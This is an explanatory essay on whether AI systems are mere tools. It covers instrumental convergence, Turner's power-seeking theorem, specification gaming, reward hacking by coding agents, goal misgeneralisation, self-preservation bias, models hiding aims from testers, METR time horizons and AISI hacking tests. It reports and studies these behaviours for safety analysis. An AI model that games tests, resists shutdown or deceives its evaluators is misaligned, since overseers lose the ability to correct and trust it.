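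Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score "efficacy", meaning how much a system can change and how much that matters to people. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players and chose its own moves, but it could affect nothing beyond the board, so it gets 1. Waymo's car gets 4 because it moves among people. Efficacy depends heavily on what a system is connected to. Giving a chatbot a browser, a bank account and a command line makes it far more consequential without making it more intelligent.

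### "Not general, therefore safe"

A system does not need general intelligence to harm people other than its operators. Narrow systems were involved in the flash crash and in the Patriot missile strikes that killed three friendly airmen. But narrowness does limit the kinds of harm a system can cause. A trading program cannot break into a hospital's computers, however badly its owner has configured it.

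Morris and colleagues expect that the risks of general systems below the Expert level will probably come more from what people do with them than from the systems themselves. They expect the most extreme risks to arise mostly at the top two levels, where a system might outperform its operators on many tasks and deceive them. If so, the tool claim would hold for weaker systems but fail for very strong ones.

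Morris and colleagues' levels describe how a system does on most tasks, but a dangerous act may need only a few. A model could be mediocre at half the tasks and still be better than its operators at finding holes in their security. A system's average performance is useful for judging whether it could replace a person in a varied job, but its best abilities can matter more for judging danger. Morris and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that the order in which a system gains abilities matters, for instance if it learns chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can attack critical infrastructure, create a pandemic pathogen or carry out AI research without human help.

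### "General, therefore independent"

Some definitions of AGI conflate capability with autonomy. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a system that always waited for approval would not count, however capable it was. Morris and colleagues say instead that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not determine which level people choose. A laboratory could build an AGI and use it only to answer questions. Similarly, even if fully self-driving cars became common, learners would still need cars they had to drive themselves.

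The examples of the Riemann hypothesis proof, the robotaxi and the chatbot all support this separation. But the separation concerns the autonomy that people permit, and a more capable system may be able to get around limits that a weaker one can't. Scores for general intelligence don't measure whether a system would do this when a limit gets in the way of its task.

### The abilities that matter for risk

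Hendrycks and colleagues describe "self-sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely without people, acquire resources and defend its own existence. This concept is a better guide to the independence claim than AGI because it covers the abilities a system would need to escape its operators' control. The system would have to work for long periods without help, an ability researchers measure with time horizons. It would also need to get into computers it was not supposed to use, obtain money or computing power, and keep a copy of itself running.

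A system would also pose more risk if it could hide its behaviour from the people checking it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and they warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A system could do all this without matching people at every task, such as making music or folding laundry.

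The weaknesses of current systems offer limited protection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that poor memory severely limits a model's pursuit of long-term goals. Yet an agent may be able to resume a task after a restart using notes in a file, though these are a clumsy substitute for human memory. The lack of physical skill is probably a stronger barrier to lasting independence, because people still build the data centres, supply the power and replace the broken parts. It would do much less to prevent an agent from causing damage over a network before people shut it down.

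## Why might a learning system come to act against its operator's wishes?

A system could have every ability it needed to escape its operator's control and never use them for that purpose. The bolder half of the independence claim therefore needs a reason why a system that people built to be useful would work against them. The usual argument has five premises:

1. Training rewards the success that developers can measure, which may differ from what they meant.
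2. A system may learn an aim that differs from the intended one, even if the reward was right.
3. The same instrumental goals, such as gaining access, gathering resources and staying switched on, serve many different aims.
4. Capable systems find ways to achieve those instrumental goals.
5. Operators delegate more and more to such systems because it pays.

If all five claims are true, some systems will evade or resist their operators even though nobody intended them to. The claims about training have good experimental support, but the claim about instrumental goals is more disputed.

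### The history of the argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce things people did not put into them, rejecting an early form of the tool claim. His example was a kind of checkers program that learned from its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener also worried that a machine could cause harm by following its instructions. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they need to check beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

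Wiener's machines cause trouble because someone chose their purpose badly. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk (transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) that even a harmless purpose could make a machine dangerous. He said a robot built to play chess would resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess when it is off, and would try to copy itself on to other machines and steal resources. He called such tendencies "basic AI drives".

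The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could spend its time counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

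In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) restate the argument as it applies to current methods, which train AI to imitate people and to maximise rewards. They treat a badly specified reward and a wrongly learned goal as separate causes of the same danger, either of which would be enough. They consider the likelihood of catastrophe unknown, but argue for caution because the harm could be extreme and nobody has ruled it out.

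### Rewarding the wrong thing

The standard example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. Researchers trained a program by reinforcement learning to maximise the score, assuming this would make it race well. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

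The tool claim easily accounts for this case, since people picked the wrong measure and the program maximised it. But a better measure can be hard to write. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. To prevent this, the reward would also have to cover which way up the red block was and whether it was lined up with the blue one. Asking people to judge the result does not always help either. A simulated hand learned to hover between an object and the camera, which fooled the person judging whether it had grasped the object.

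A strong learning algorithm may find intricate ways to earn reward without doing what its operator intended, including ways that a weaker algorithm might never find. A carelessly designed reward can therefore do more harm as algorithms improve.

Language models now provide similar evidence. Developers train coding models on real software problems and reward them when their code passes tests. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) tested leading models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to get the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The attempts ranged from searching the project's history for the official fix to searching the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Gui considers this a "learned shortcut" acquired in training environments that did leak the answer.

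If so, developers could prevent much of it by cleaning up those environments, but might have to be very thorough. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which cheating in just 1% of a model's earlier training examples led to severe cheating during later reinforcement learning. More training does not reliably fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests on small grid puzzles, where models earned high visible rewards while failing on a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning did not correct this in the models the researchers trained, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they encountered the safe one.

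Rewards based on human opinion have a related weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without improving the answers.

Such behaviour also occurs outside laboratories. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* reports more than 3,000 cases, from coding agents that disabled a failing test to the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. People rarely post about tasks that went well, so these cases cannot show how common the problem is.

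### Learning the wrong aim from the right reward

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In its version of the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

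The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, as its developers intended. But in every training level, going right also led to the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn. An agent that lost its skills in a new setting would mostly fail, whereas this one kept its skills and used them to do something its developers did not want.

The word "aim" requires some care, because Langosco and colleagues infer the aim from behaviour. The agent acts as though it were maximising a different reward, but a simple habit of moving right might look much the same.

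Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which coincidence to break, while the developers of a language model have no list of everything that happened to go with reward during its training. Predicting what a system will pursue in new settings is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it by training agents in more than 100 different ways and testing each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

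Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose answers by their position.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the worry about instrumental goals. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. But the agent had learned to collect keys for their own sake, and it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned it nothing.

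### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom's thesis concerns means that are useful for almost any goal. Extra computing power could help both an agent that books trips and one that designs drugs, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalizes this idea. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and proves that in many environments keeping options open is the best policy under most reward functions.

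A small example shows the core of the theorem. Suppose an agent can enter a shutdown state or continue to any of three other end states, A, B and C. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. Rewards collected on the way do not affect its long-run average, so the best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward.

Now suppose that chance sets the four rewards, each drawn independently from the same distribution, such as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward:

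probability that shutdown is best = 1/4

probability that avoiding shutdown is best = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

If an agent can end in shutdown or in any of n other states, and each is equally likely to be the best outcome, then the best policy avoids shutdown with probability n/(n + 1). That probability is 1/2 with one alternative, 9/10 with nine and 99/100 with ninety-nine. The agent doesn't need to fear shutdown for this to hold, because shutdown is a single outcome and an agent that stays on can choose among the others.

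The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- The agent can reach every end state, and knows what each one pays.
- It always follows the best possible policy.
- Only its long-run average reward counts.
- The rewards are independent draws from one distribution with no ties, so nobody has deliberately made shutdown more or less attractive.

Turner and colleagues' general result holds without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18, which is again 3/4. The theorem also covers much larger environments, as long as they have the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

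### Do trained systems fit the theorem?

The 3/4 figure is a share of possible reward functions. It would be the chance that a real system avoids shutdown only if developers chose reward functions at random. In practice, they can try to make shutdown the best outcome whenever an operator asks for it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

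It is also doubtful that trained systems maximise reward at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Training uses reward to adjust a model's numbers, but the finished model need not seek it. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching coins but learned to run to the right. That experiment is the best support for the claim that systems can learn the wrong aims, but it also makes it harder to apply a theorem about perfect reward-maximisers to trained systems.

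This doubt also applies to an argument from Bengio and colleagues. They compare a future AI to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish and, once grown, takes the fish from its trainer's hands. An AI that understood its own training might realise that its reward is a number in a computer's memory. It could seize control of that memory, and would then need to stop people from switching it off. The argument works only if training has made the system seek the reward itself rather than something else. Omohundro drew a similar distinction in 2008. A chess robot that aims for a high number in its win counter can change the counter, but one that aims to win real games gains nothing by doing so.

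Later work extended the mathematics beyond perfect agents. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli also proved a result in 2022 for a broad class of decision-makers that can be switched from one objective to others in the same family. But counting possible objectives does not show which ones training tends to produce.

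Philosophers have questioned how much follows from the convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. More money would help a travel agent book a better trip, for instance, but that does not mean the agent would keep acquiring money and control until nobody could stop it. Dmitri Gallow has argued that divergence is natural too, since agents with different goals may choose different intermediate strategies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the safety concern remains despite such critiques, but that they change what its supporters have to show by experiment.

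*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis but argues that its predictive value is limited. Often no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others, so the thesis does not help predict what the agent will do. It is more informative when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. On this account, the thesis is a better guide to very powerful future systems than to the agents companies run now.

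### Does a machine need a drive to survive?

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that the task alone gives a chess-playing robot a reason to stay on, even without an instinct for survival. He is replying to the many people who objected to his argument because machines did not evolve and have no such instinct. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading here. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. The engineer Cheng Siong Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, similarly argues that AI agents in recent experiments resisted deactivation because they had goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation.

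The reply answers the objection about instinct, but it does not apply to every system that has a task. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the program's search space. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which compare board positions that contain no information about the computer or its power supply. To protect itself, a system would have to connect being switched off with failing at its task, and it would need some way to prevent the shutdown. A language-model agent can meet both conditions, since it has learned from text about computers and may have access to a command line.

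An agent also has a reason to resist shutdown only if shutdown would interfere with its goal. Suppose a user tells the agent booking her Lisbon trip to stop halfway. Her instruction conflicts with the agent's goal if that goal is to book the trip, but not if it is to do what she currently wants. Omohundro admits that his argument fails for some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. Willingness to stop on request is a much less strange exception, and developers have good reason to train it.

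Tests of whether they have succeeded can be hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether a new model should replace the one in use. When assigned the role of the existing model, they tended to favour keeping it if the new one was only slightly better, and did so less as the gap widened. When assigned the role of the new model, most favoured the replacement if it had any advantage at all. This bias could matter if a company asked a model for advice about replacing it, but it is very different from resisting being switched off. Safe behaviour can also be misleading. In the grid puzzles, models scored well on a test of whether they would allow an interruption, but only because they had misunderstood the puzzle.

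### Finding the means

A system with the wrong aim does little harm if it cannot find a way to act on that aim. Specification gaming shows that learning systems often find ways that nobody specified. The racing boat found its lagoon through trial and error, and simulated trading programs learned in a similar way to hold back their trading without any agreement. The coding models' behaviour looks more like planning, since they moved on to increasingly specialised ways of getting the answer.

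Whether this was really planning affects how developers can prevent it. If the models were repeating shortcuts that had been rewarded in training, as Gui thinks, developers can stop rewarding those shortcuts and expect fewer of them. But a model that works out what stands between it and its aim may look for another way when one is blocked, and an operator who can interrupt it would be one of the obstacles.

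Bengio and colleagues expect this danger to grow as systems become more capable. They add that an AI weaker than its operators would do best to hide a conflicting aim until it could pursue that aim successfully. Good behaviour under supervision would then be poor evidence of a good aim, which is a serious problem for anyone testing such a system and also makes the argument hard to refute. To tell whether a well-behaved system was safe or hiding a conflicting aim, researchers would need evidence from inside the model, or from situations in which it did not expect anyone to check.

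### The pressure to delegate

Some people have proposed avoiding these problems by building AI that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky developed this idea of "tool AI" in the early 2010s and compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that such tools will lose out to agents. Much of the essay is about what people want, and someone who uses a map would usually prefer to get to the destination without having to drive.

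Human approval also takes time. Suppose a program and the person checking it each take one second per decision. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total only from 2 seconds to 1.1, with the person accounting for 91% of the remaining delay. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed. Each improvement in the program therefore makes removing the person more tempting. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some of those mistakes were just misclicks.

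Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and look things up. An agent can behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This argument is less convincing than the economic one because it compares ideal systems, while much of a real language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world.

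Despite the economic pressure for autonomy, financial firms were still cautious about autonomous trading in 2026. But Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries favours increasingly autonomous systems. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could check the actions that agents propose. They admit that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened, and if Branwen's argument is right, many people would probably want to do so.

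The tool claim is right that delegation is a human choice. However, a firm that keeps people in the loop may lose business to one that does not, so operators are less free to choose than the claim implies. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI properly because they trust it too much or because competition pushes them to automate. This can happen even if no system ever resists anyone. But an operator who has stopped checking a system's work will take longer to find out if it has learned an aim that nobody intended.

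## How much can today's AI agents do alone, and how much are they allowed to?

Researchers measure how much AI agents can do alone mainly by giving them longer and longer tasks until they start to fail. How much freedom operators give agents is a separate question, and the fullest data on it come from Anthropic, which can study how people use its Claude models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

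METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sums up an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates after testing new models.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the original experiments, METR paid them extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or didn't finish within eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's first paper on the method. The length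 of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three experts take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task's length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours.

The agents then attempt each of the same tasks six times. Software gives the model tools and returns the results of its commands, and a program scores the outcome. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, a form of specification gaming, so METR looks for suspicious runs and several people review them before it calculates any results.

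Finally, METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. The curve is logistic, which means that it is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is 1/2.

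### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.7. Its 80% horizon is the value of t that makes the probability 0.8. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the logistic formula makes the natural logarithm of the odds equal to β × log₂(h/t):

0.7 × log₂(12/t) = ln 4 = 1.386

log₂(12/t) = 1.98

t = 12 / 2^1.98 ≈ 3 hours

With this slope, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. They are 4 to 1 at 3 hours, 2 to 1 at 6, 1 to 1 at 12 and 1 to 2 at 24. A slope of 1.4 would raise the 80% horizon from 3 hours to about 6, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in reliability.

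The same curve puts this agent's 99% horizon at only about 8 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. But an operator deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a payroll system would care more about the 99% horizon than about the 12-hour figure.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might take only two or three hours to finish a task that takes a person 12. An agent could also work for a week on a problem it never solves without raising its horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated, not as one long task. A typical long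 task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each fix reveals another fault.

The curve also averages over tasks that differ widely. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon then of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

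### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used a larger set of tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. Growth looks faster when it is calculated from more recent models.

| Models included | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year at that rate |
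|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the acceleration comes from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling times were 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already use a large share of companies' computing budgets and that share can no longer rise so quickly.

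The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to just over 12. Changing the test tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered an early GPT-4's by 57%.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the rest. If an agent passes nearly all the tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond most of the data, and one or two more failures can change it by many hours. METR is working on harder tasks, but a horizon of 20 or 40 hours measured with the current set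 is most safely read as "long" rather than as a specific number. The warning was still the latest entry in the page's list of updates in August.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon of leading models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the February estimate assumed a cap on how much text a model could process in each attempt. AISI has since found that raising such caps changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast they appear to improve, so a published horizon depends partly on how much money the tester was willing to spend.

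### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. An engineer at a company knows why a colleague wrote the code in an odd way, which customer will complain if it changes, and how soon the manager needs the work. METR therefore compares an agent with an eight-hour horizon to a new hire or freelancer who has eight hours and no background knowledge, and does not claim that the agent could do an experienced employee's day of work.

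In METR's original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different. Across all economically valuable tasks, it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent might manage a day of programming but only minutes of another job.

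Some critics think the figures are too low. Human experts also fail more often as tasks get longer, so it may be fairer to compare how quickly agents' and people's success rates fall. In the discussion of the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant argues that by Claude 4.5, the models' success rate fell with task length about as gradually as people's. If so, an agent that matches people on short tasks might match them on tasks of any length, and a single number of hours would stop making sense. The participant admits that the trend in these rates of decline is noisy, and there are few long tasks to test the argument on, so it is more useful as a warning about the measure than as an estimate of what agents can do.

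### Simulated company networks

Breaking into a company's network is less clearly defined than most of METR's tasks, because the attacker has to find a way in and then work out what to do next. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are imitation networks cut off from real ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

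AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's computer security authority. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates a larger, better-protected business. Its designers analysed the likely threats and had the security design reviewed, as AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They left no deliberate weakness for the models to find.

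On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised the Zero Energy network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. That running time is not comparable to a METR time horizon, which is based on how long a task takes humans, because nobody has said how long a human team would have needed.

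The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with hacking. A setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network (Thesis9, 2026, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*). A real company's defenders might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations need to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

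The result is strong evidence that the models can attack a network, but almost no evidence that they would do so on their own, because the testers asked them to. Safeguards also determine what a model is allowed to do. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is the same model with limits on what it will help people do.

### Agents at work in AI companies

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, where the work is real and much of it is messy. OpenAI published figures on this in *Research acceleration* in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI said people were still central to developing AI.

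METR had already estimated that Opus 4.5, a model from the previous year, had an even chance of completing tasks of more than five hours. The two sets of tasks are too different to compare exactly, and OpenAI's staff may save their hardest problems for the agents. But the difference is in the direction we would expect from METR's warning about tidy tasks.

Anthropic let a small METR team spend 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that it may not apply to more complex work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the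 estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in *Gemini 4 Argon*, its October 2026 safety report on its new model, that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up some parts of the work while people slow down the rest, but his was more optimistic.

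An engineer may step in because the agent is stuck, because the engineer wants a different design, or because the company requires someone to take responsibility for each change to its code. Only the first reason is a limit on what the agent can do, so people's continued involvement does not by itself show that agents are incapable.

### How long people let an agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of how much freedom people give agents. It draws partly on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The researchers timed each turn, which runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

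The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

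Turn length rose smoothly, even when new models came out. If ability alone had driven the rise, it should have jumped with each release, so Anthropic thinks other causes contributed, such as experienced users trusting the agent with more ambitious work. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

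By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

These two trends fit together if users are moving from approving each command to monitoring the agent as it works. Someone who checks each command before it runs has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets commands run has to watch for trouble and step in. The higher rate of interruption suggests that many experienced users are still watching, but it does not show that they catch the problems that matter. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder jobs that need more correction.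 Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic concedes that it does not know whether Claude stops at the right moments.

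### What the agents are doing

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude itself judged how risky each call was, how independently the agent seemed to be acting, and whether a person was involved.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% showed some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Most of the highly autonomous work, such as sending meeting reminders, carried little risk, but some agents appeared to be trading cryptocurrency on their own. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real, and it thinks many of the most alarming calls came from security tests.

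A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one conveniently, and the people who attempt them are probably more experienced. As a result, human involvement is lowest on the tasks where an agent has the most opportunity to choose its own methods.

In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore best read as a maximum, though companies may review an agent's work later in ways Anthropic cannot see. The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in this sample. Most may be as minor as an email to a customer, but the risk depends on the few that are more serious.

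The study is also limited to one company's models over a few months. It counts actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits a file hundreds of times counts for more than one that makes a single bank transfer. The researchers examined each action separately, so they could not see whether a series of harmless actions added up to something harmful. Anthropic also sells these agents, and its advice that regulators should not require human approval for every action is in its commercial interest. However, the finding that experienced users stop approving each action supports that advice.

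Newer data show that use has grown but reveal less about how much agents are allowed to do. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also reports that the share of projects showing signs of a coding agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Some OpenAI researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing in a day, according to Udinmwen, and no one can read every command agents run at that scale.

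### Is permission behind ability?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with its own 99.9th percentile turn length of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two numbers measure different things. The warning deserves more weight than the comparison, because if an agent works five times as fast as a person, it does three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes, and most of the gap disappears for the longest turns. The typical turn lasts 45 seconds, probably because most requests are small.

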